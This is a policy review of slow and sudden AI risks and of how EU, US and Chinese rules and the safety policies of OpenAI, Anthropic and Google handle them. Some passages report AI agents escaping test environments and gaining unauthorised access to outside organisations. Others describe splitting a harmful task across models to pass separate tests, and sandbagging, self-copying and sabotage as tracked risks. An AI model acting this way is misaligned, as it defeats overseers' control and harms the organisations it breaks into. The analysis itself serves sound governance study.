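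Paz adds that companies react to regulation itself. They may split a product into modules that each stay below a legal threshold, or move part of it to another country. An inspector who checked the modules separately could approve them all. Paz's evidence comes from engineering students, and he extends it to AI by analogy, so it suggests such effects are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

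Attackers can also combine systems. Williams and colleagues note that models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than any one of them alone. For example, an attacker could give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a capable model with strict safeguards, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model with none. Both models might pass when tested separately, the capable one because it refuses harmful requests and the weaker one because it shows no dangerous skills.

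### Costs that fall on people outside the firm

A company can assess a risk correctly and still make a decision that is bad for everyone else. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard technique called risk-bearing capacity, which limits risk to the amount an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. Suppose a company worth €1 billion sells a product that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €50 billion of damage. The expected damage is €50 million a year, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only €1 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for €5 million a year would prevent ten times its cost in expected damage, but it would still cost the company more than it saved, however accurately the company tested its product.

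Slower harms can involve the same mismatch. Employers must pay for workers' social insurance and follow rules on wages and safety, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI brings few equivalent costs. A company that replaces staff with AI saves this money, while the government loses social insurance contributions and income tax. Employers and workers also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over. Each decision may be sensible, but if most employers in a profession stop training beginners, there will eventually be too few experts to check the AI's work. An employer's risk assessment would include that shortage only if the employer expected to suffer from it.

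Courts can sometimes make companies responsible for such shared harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully argue that better precautions at that mine alone would not have saved the worker. Given the exposure at the other four, each mine's marginal risk is zero. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. This remedy requires a victim who can show an injury and name the companies that contributed to it, which is rarely possible when the harm is a general loss of skills or trust.

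### Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe

An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Writers on AI usually picture it as a single event in which an extremely capable system acts against people and nobody can stop it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative alternative. In her account, AI causes many smaller disruptions to markets, democratic institutions and social trust, which interact and weaken society's resilience. Eventually a moderate shock sets off failures that spread from one system to another, and society never recovers.

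The detailed scenario in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) includes manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. These could make one another worse. For example, a cyberattack on the power supply would be much harder to handle if people no longer believed official instructions and the government could not afford repairs.

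Accumulation is the harder step, because societies also repair damage. Suppose AI causes five units of damage each year and society repairs 10% of the existing damage. The total never rises above 50 units, since at that level repairs match the new damage. If society repairs only 5% a year, the total approaches 100 units and passes 80 after 32 years. If collapse becomes possible at 80, the same yearly harm could cause collapse in the second society but not in the first. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends on how fast society repairs damage and where the threshold lies. She discusses how researchers might set such thresholds but leaves their values to other work.

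The claim that the harm would be permanent also needs support, because countries have recovered from wars, famines and depressions. Kasirzadeh expects a worse outcome because modern systems depend on one another, so they could fail together and leave nothing intact from which to rebuild. That is possible, but it requires a much larger failure than the disruptions her account begins with.

### Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment

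Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do before it disappears.

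If AI takes over most work, this dependence weakens. Companies adopt AI because they can copy it cheaply and run it day and night, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't. Less money reaches workers, so they have less influence as consumers. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI businesses and less from citizens. Automated surveillance and policing make governments less reliant on people's loyalty.

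Losses in one area weaken the defences in another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit lobbying for rules that let them replace more, much as tobacco companies spent money to influence laws and public attitudes. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but lose any real influence over the future. In the worst, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs.

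This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, passed every test, and never deceived anyone or tried to seize power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of the scenario, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford necessities. Because this chain has no single culprit or defining event, the paper places much of the risk management in its later steps, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

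The argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil, which depend less on taxpayers and can become less responsive to them. This supports the claim, but Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, with institutions it built before the oil arrived. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues can correctly reply that even these governments rely on human workers for nearly everything they do, and that nobody has yet seen a society without this reliance. But this also means that the evidence for their central claim is indirect.

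The argument also has six main steps, so moderate doubts about several of them can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. For illustration, if each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 53% likely. If each were 70% likely, the conclusion would be about 12% likely.

### Would institutions adapt in time?

Jedlička mainly objects that both arguments leave out resistance. In his reading, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but ignore feedback that would reduce it, and they treat the public almost as spectators. People have fought back against technologies that threatened their livelihoods, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them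 organise. Institutions also differ between countries. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections could soften the effects of job losses, and that China's government could restrict how companies use AI. For humans to lose influence both globally and permanently, all of these obstacles would have to fail.

This objection is serious but not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider countermeasures and argue that some would only move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could still buy what they need, but they would depend on the government for that income and lose the leverage they once had as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect advanced surveillance to let governments detect and stop protests early.

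The historical examples are mixed too. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. He also expects possible conflict between people who live off AI and people who lose their livelihoods to it, and proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause. If he is right, gradual decline is less likely and violent upheaval is more likely.

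The strength of Jedlička's objection depends largely on how much a country would lose economically by keeping people in charge. If insisting on human decision-makers made its economy fall behind those of its rivals by 1% a year, after 20 years it would be about 18% smaller relative to theirs, which a rich country might accept. At 10% a year, it would be about 88% smaller, and the country could struggle to defend itself. Kulveit and colleagues assume that the loss will be large. Jedlička's objection is much stronger if the loss turns out to be small, or if countries agree on common rules so that none of them has to bear it alone.

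### What evidence could count against these arguments?

Both arguments are also hard to disprove. In the milder version of disempowerment, people lose influence while the economy grows and they live comfortably, so good economic news is not evidence against it. A long period of calm is not evidence against Kasirzadeh's scenario either, because slow damage can go unnoticed until a shock reveals it. She does not specify the critical thresholds, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no external reference point for measuring how well a society serves human interests. A critic could fairly complain that almost any events over the next ten years would fit both arguments. The decisive hypothesis has a similar weakness, since an AI takeover that has not happened might still happen.

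Researchers can still test some of the separate steps, however. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that come to rely on AI profits instead of workers' taxes should become less responsive to voters. If several countries made this change and kept strong democratic control, that would be good evidence against their central claim. If Kasirzadeh is right, shocks of a similar size should do more damage as AI spreads, and recovery should take longer. Both predictions would take years to check, and some of the changes could become very hard to reverse in the meantime.

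## What do laws and official codes require for harms that have not happened yet?

A company has little commercial reason to look for harm that would mainly affect outsiders years after it sells a product. Governments can require it to look, but they first have to decide which future harms count. Lawmakers and officials in Europe, the United States and China have made quite different choices.

| Law or code | Future harms that count | Who must look for them |
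|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Large-scale harm linked to the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers of those models |
| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content, and damage to rights, elections, security, health and children | The largest online platforms and search engines |
| California's SB 53 | Single incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, that happen in certain ways | Mainly large developers of the most advanced models |
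| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same, from January 2027 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Technical faults, misuse and wider effects on society | Nobody is legally bound; it advises developers, service providers and users |

### Systemic risk in the AI Act's sense

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a risk to count as systemic. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread widely from the developer to the companies that build products on the model, and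 on to their customers.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" cover future harms, so a developer cannot ignore a risk just because nobody has been hurt yet. The first condition is much narrower, because the risk must be specific to advanced capabilities. A shared AI provider can suffer an outage even if its model is several years old, so that risk doesn't clearly qualify. Nor does the loss of workers' skills, if fairly ordinary models are enough to make people stop practising. A biological attack that only the newest models could help someone plan meets the condition easily. In practice, this is the result of the conflict with financial research that Hacker and colleagues pointed out.

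The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add other models to this group. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack, but it gives few details on how to do so.

### How the Code of Practice works

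The details are in the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Thirteen independent experts developed the full Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, along with xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's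 *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can write and run software for hours without help. The developer's staff first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They consider past incidents and near misses, information from regulators, and research that isn't about any particular model, such as literature reviews, expert interviews and forecasts of general trends.

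They then examine the nature of each risk and its possible sources, of which the Code lists 37. Some are abilities, such as finding security flaws or evading human oversight. Others are tendencies, such as deceiving people or colluding with other AI systems. The rest concern the model's circumstances, including how many people use it and how it interacts with other models, and these at least give staff a reason to look beyond the single system.

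For every risk that remains on the list, the staff write scenarios. In one, a criminal group asks the model to examine software that many hospitals use. The model finds a flaw and writes an attack, and the group locks patients' records and demands a ransom. The staff work out step by step how this could happen: whether criminals could get access, whether the model could find such a flaw, whether hospitals would stop the attack, and how long they would take to recover. They test the model's abilities and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of figures or ratings such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

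Finally, the developer compares the result with criteria it set earlier, usually systemic risk tiers, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. A tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can find and exploit serious flaws without expert help. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer adds a safety margin because its tests may have missed an ability, the model may improve later, or attackers may get round the safeguards.

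If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from sale. It must also act when it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. The test covers each risk separately and the model's overall systemic risk, so a developer cannot approve several moderate risks without considering them together. It does not have to include the risk from its competitors' models.

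These requirements depend on how much risk the developer considers acceptable. The Code, like NIST's framework, sets no limit. But the Code does require the developer to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The developer must also decide which of its staff are responsible for managing risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this work into overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the process works. The people in these roles need money, staff, information and computing power. This partly addresses the problem of risks that nobody owns, but only within a single company.

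### Four compulsory risks and many optional ones

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its own search turns up:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Threats to democratic processes, economic security, privacy, mental health and the environment, along with the concentration of power, have a weaker status than the four compulsory risks. Samwald and colleagues offer them as examples that signatories draw on when they compile the first list of risks. After examining one of them, a developer may conclude that it is not systemic in the AI Act's sense and set it aside, with no need for a scenario, estimate or acceptance criteria. If the developer keeps the risk, it can use other criteria when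 tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for the four compulsory risks.

The Code also describes six characteristics that help determine whether a risk is systemic. They fit a sudden attack better than a slow social change, though by less than one might expect. The ratings here are illustrative and do not come from the Code.

| Characteristic | Biological attack planned with a model's help | Gradual loss of trust in information |
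|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Yes | Partly |
| Grows with the model's reach | Slightly | Yes |
| Can happen faster than people can respond | Yes | No |
| Can trigger other systemic risks | Yes | Yes |
| Is hard or impossible to reverse | Yes | Probably |
| A few people or events can cause great harm | Yes | Rarely |

The Code's third characteristic, "high velocity", clearly favours sudden risks. Irreversibility can fit slow risks just as well, because an institution that loses its staff and reputation over ten years may take a generation to rebuild. Slow risks can also cascade. If people stop believing official information, they may ignore advice during an epidemic, and the loss of trust then becomes a public health problem. The Code sets no minimum number of characteristics and does not weight them, so a developer could reasonably keep the loss of trust on its list.

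The larger obstacle is the Act's requirement that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities. To show that the loss of trust meets this requirement, a developer would have to separate the effect of the newest models from the effects of older models, social media and ordinary politics. The developer also has a financial reason not to try, since every additional risk means more scenarios, tests and paperwork.

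There are sensible reasons to keep the compulsory list short. Experts can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and a developer can often reduce the danger by changing the model or limiting access. A developer has far less influence over an election or a labour market. The manipulation category covers some slow harm, such as a long campaign to change voters' beliefs. But it concerns the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, so it fits less well if trust declines because millions of people receive plausible but mistaken answers that nobody planned.

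Developers that drop an optional risk must still describe their search for risks to the AI Office, which can ask for more evidence. Signatories publish only summaries, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so an outside researcher may never learn that a company considered economic security and set it aside.

### The duty to forecast

For each risk with tiers, a signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

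Suppose a developer's best model has reached tier 2 for cyberattacks. The company thinks there is a 15% chance that it will have a tier 3 model within six months, 50% within a year and 85% within two years. The safeguards for tier 3 would take nine months to build. Assuming the probability rises steadily between the forecast dates, there is about a 33% chance that the model will arrive before the safeguards if work on them starts today, and about a 59% chance if work starts in six months. Even a rough forecast can therefore help managers decide when to begin.

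This is the Code's clearest requirement to anticipate risks, but it covers only when a developer's own models will gain an ability. That may be long before or after anyone uses the ability to do harm, and a rival's model may gain it first. The requirement also excludes risks without tiers, which probably include many of the slow ones. Developers define their own tiers, so a company that sets the next tier very high can truthfully forecast that its models won't reach it for years.

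The Code allows developers to use forecasts and surveys that they produce together, but does not require it. The Signatory Taskforce, where signatories meet the AI Office, discussed pooled industry forecasts in March 2026. Pooling could help because each company knows things about its own research that outsiders don't, and a combined figure would reveal less about any one company's plans. But the companies would need to define tiers the same way, or an average of their forecast dates would have no clear meaning. They may also share mistaken assumptions, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that the forecast is right.

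According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office explained at the Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026 how data on people's use of a released model can improve risk assessments. The Office also discussed clauses that let a developer relax its own limits when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. It said that developers should rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards. This restriction is useful because marginal assessments can let risk rise gradually.

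Other parts of the Code set shorter horizons. When a developer reviews its safety framework, normally every 12 months, it must consider how it expects to develop and sell models over the next 12 months. Its report on a model must describe the techniques it plans to use over the next six months. Under an introductory clause on precaution, developers should also extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they look for risks. A developer could use those trends to study how a profession's skills might change over ten years, but no measure in the Code requires a scenario that long.

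### What enforcement has followed since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models and order a provider to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulation on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

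The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests come before any formal investigation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account from December 2026, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

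Two incidents made the questions more urgent. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had led its work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

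The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. These are reasonable priorities after two break-ins, but her description did not include the forecasts of future tiers.

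The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the testing incidents. The Commission could argue otherwise, because its guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, well before release. The Code also covers development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could require a company to assess the risk of losing control of the model it sells, yet have little power over a more capable model that escapes during a test.

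The AI Office also has limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Office does look ahead itself, and on 16 November it presented an advisory body with a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

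### What the Digital Services Act assessments contained

The EU already had experience making companies search for systemic risks. Since 2023, the Digital Services Act has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to do this every year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on these risks. One of the law's four categories of risk is the spread of illegal content. The other three cover actual or foreseeable damage to fundamental rights; to public debate, elections and public security; and to public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being, including through gender-based violence.

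This list covers slow harm more firmly than the AI Code does. A platform must assess risks to elections and mental health even when they don't depend on advanced technology. It must also consider how its design contributes to those risks, including the algorithms that select what people see. It must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks, and an independent auditor checks its compliance. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

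Platforms published a first round of reports in November 2024 and a second in late 2025. Many used a method close to the ordinary risk management cycle. For each category, staff rated the inherent risk, described the company's safeguards and rated the residual risk. A video platform might rate the inherent risk to children as high, list its age limits and parental controls, and conclude that the residual risk was low.

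In March 2025, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign and research organisations, published an analysis criticising the first round of reports for concentrating on what users post and paying too little attention to the platforms' own design. The reports also contained little data that outsiders could use to check whether the safeguards worked, and little about consultation with the people at risk. These criticisms matter because a platform that rates both the danger and its own safeguards can conclude that the risk is under control without showing that anyone is safer.

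Publication was also slow. The first group of platforms had to complete their assessments by August 2023, but the public could not read the reports until about 15 months later. With a delay that long, a warning about an election could easily appear after the election. Reports are delayed because auditors need time and some details could help criminals, but the delay makes them more useful for judging a platform's past conduct than for preventing harm.

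Regulators can check some risk assessments with simple tests. In July 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the shopping platform Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. It objected that Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. Officials could make test purchases and find unsafe toys and electronics. They have no similarly simple test for damage to public debate. AI developers face the same difficulty, and they have even less experience of the harm they are trying to assess.

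The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act overlap when a platform builds a general-purpose model into its service. According to a recital of the AI Act, a platform that manages the model's risks under the Digital Services Act should normally count as meeting the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant new systemic risks appear in the model. This avoids duplicate work, but weaknesses in the platform's assessments can carry over to AI risk management.

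### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

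Because of the words "single incident", a model that helps one attacker injure 60 people can qualify, but 1,000 separate incidents that each injure ten people do not. The limit also excludes a gradual loss of skills or trust, however severe. This makes the law easier to apply, since officials can count deaths and damage, but it means the law covers almost no cumulative risk.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review it at least once a year. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe any role outside evaluators played. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

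SB 53 does not require a developer to forecast when it will reach the next threshold, and it has no general ban on releasing a model with unacceptable risk. A developer is mainly liable for failing to publish what the law requires, making false statements about its risks or breaking its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore comply more easily than one that promised a great deal.

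California's law is clearer than the EU's about models that developers use internally. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from these models, including the risk that a model gets around its controls, and send summaries to California's emergency services office, normally every three months. This lets the state learn about a dangerous model before the public can buy it, although the state depends on the company's account.

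New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of it with California's approach, including California's definition of catastrophic risk.

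New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Faster reports should help the state respond, but only after something has gone wrong. New York will rely on much the same company frameworks as California for risks that have not yet caused an incident.

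### China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

China's framework covers a wider range of future harms. A national cybersecurity standards committee and the country's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. Version 1.0 divided risks into those from the technology itself and those from its use. Version 2.0 adds a third group for AI's broader effects on society and the environment.

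These effects include disruption to employment, heavy demand for resources, wider social divisions and emotional dependence on human-like chatbots. The framework also covers loss of control, in which future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power. It therefore includes both slow and sudden harms, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for either. It proposes grading risks on five levels according to where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. Grading by how widely people use a system could draw attention to cumulative risks.

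The framework's weakness is that nobody has a legal duty to follow it. It recommends technical and organisational measures to developers, service providers and users, but a company that ignores them and never studies job losses breaks no rule. Even a company that follows the framework gets little help estimating when such losses might occur or how large they would be.

China does have binding rules for particular risks. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete security assessments and register their algorithms. Officials can also turn concerns from the framework into law. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules that would require providers of human-like AI companions to watch for signs of emotional dependence, a harm that builds up slowly over many conversations, and to intervene.

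## Which risks do AI developers, researchers and policy documents actually examine?

Laws in Europe and the United States leave developers a lot of choice about which future harms to study and how much risk to accept. Companies explain many of these choices in their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that had published such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build many of the most capable models, have all revised theirs at least once.

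### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two groups. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tests each major new model for these abilities and prepares safeguards in advance. For the research categories, staff are still working out how the harm could happen or how to measure the ability. These categories include help with nuclear weapons, deliberately poor performance in safety tests, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI still judged its newest model against this framework in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), although it had promised a revision the month before.

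Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report that explains how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess. The first report under these rules covers what Anthropic calls "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The policy says other teams deal with other concerns through rules for users and research on AI's effects on society.

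Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a wider search, in which staff consider many risks drawn from the company's own lists, its experts and outside research, then select the areas where severe harm seems most likely. For each area, they identify the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. Google published this version, 3.1, in April, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that the company assessed a new model against the framework's capability levels in October.

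| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | No separate threshold | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that undermines human control | Under research | Threshold | Threshold |
| Manipulation of people | Outside the framework | No threshold | Exploratory threshold |
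| Loss of workers' skills | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The three companies agree most about sudden dangers that a single model could create. This is reasonable because a biological attack could kill millions of people, and a developer can test whether its model is able to help with one and block that ability. But their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent investigations would be, because the companies read one another's policies. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria, and that two of the internal reports it requires parallel Anthropic's.

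### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a risk if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** staff can describe how advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of a model's abilities can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
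- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

An engineered pandemic meets all five criteria. A slow harm is much less likely to meet them. Suppose hospitals rely on AI to read medical scans, and over fifteen years radiologists lose the ability to notice its mistakes. If this leads to one extra death per 100,000 scans, 500 million scans would mean 5,000 deaths. That is severe by OpenAI's definition, which does not require the deaths to happen in a single incident. The chain of events is plausible and arguably new, because the software of 2021 could not have replaced so much human practice.

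The risk would probably fail the measurement criterion. Staff can test how accurately a model reads scans, but that test doesn't measure how often radiologists still read scans themselves. The risk would also fail the final criterion for years, because the harm is not instantaneous and hospitals could still repair it in the third year by retraining people. By the fifteenth year, the experienced teachers may have retired, and the harm might count as irremediable. A gradual harm therefore meets this criterion only once it has become very difficult to reverse.

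Because of the word "or", a gradual process can still qualify if OpenAI judges early on that nobody could undo its results. The company describes AI self-improvement as potentially irremediable for this reason. Staff would have to make the same early judgement about lost skills or lost trust, but there they have less evidence, and a remedy nearly always looks feasible at the start.

OpenAI tracked persuasion under its framework until 2025, then removed it, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". This is partly right, because if many companies' models spread false messages during an election campaign, one developer cannot solve the problem by changing one product. OpenAI still forbids political manipulation and investigates misuse, but under this framework, an increase in a model's ability to persuade no longer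 triggers a decision about whether to release it.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's list of risks a year later because the EU's Code of Practice makes harmful manipulation a compulsory risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its duties under the Code and in California. It sets out three tiers of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks that monitoring how people use a released model may work better than testing the model beforehand. The older framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

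### What capability thresholds can represent

All three companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger further safeguards or review. OpenAI's cybersecurity category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

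To decide a model's risk level, OpenAI staff first run automated tests with warning scores set in advance. If the model reaches a warning score, a group of senior staff can ask for a closer look, perhaps from experts who try to use the model for an attack. The group then recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn staff when a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

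Capability thresholds work well when the danger depends on what a model can do, but badly when it depends on how many people use the model or what they stop doing once they have it. Software that reads medical scans has the same ability in ten hospitals as in ten thousand, so if it is below every threshold at release, it stays below them while a whole profession comes to depend on it. Under Google's rule, a model that reaches none of the framework's levels poses an acceptable risk for further development and release. Google's other safety practices might still restrict such a model, but nothing in this rule would require staff to reconsider it if its market share grew. The same difficulty arises with outages at a shared provider and with hiring models that make the same errors.

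Thresholds can work better for distant harm than for gradual harm. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage now that makes a global catastrophe much more likely later, for instance by influencing how a company trains its next models. The damage might be years away, but staff can check today whether a system has the ability and opportunity to carry out the sabotage.

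The same threshold depends partly on use, because it applies to systems that organisations rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic labels the whole list "capability or usage" thresholds. Other thresholds depend on measured effects. Anthropic would act if AI doubled the pace of AI progress, and one of OpenAI's tests for "Critical" self-improvement is whether a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

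A developer could also set a threshold for a slow harm. It might, for example, commission a study of doctors' skills once its model handled a tenth of a country's medical scans. But each company might know only its own market share, so five companies with 9% each could together handle nearly half the scans without any of them starting a study. A regulator would need to add up their shares to see the total.

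Google is the only one of the three with a separate threshold for manipulation, and it recommends relatively light protection against theft for models that reach that threshold. It reasons that the harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself. The extra time is useful only if somebody is watching for the harm and has the power to act.

### What 460,000 model cards mention

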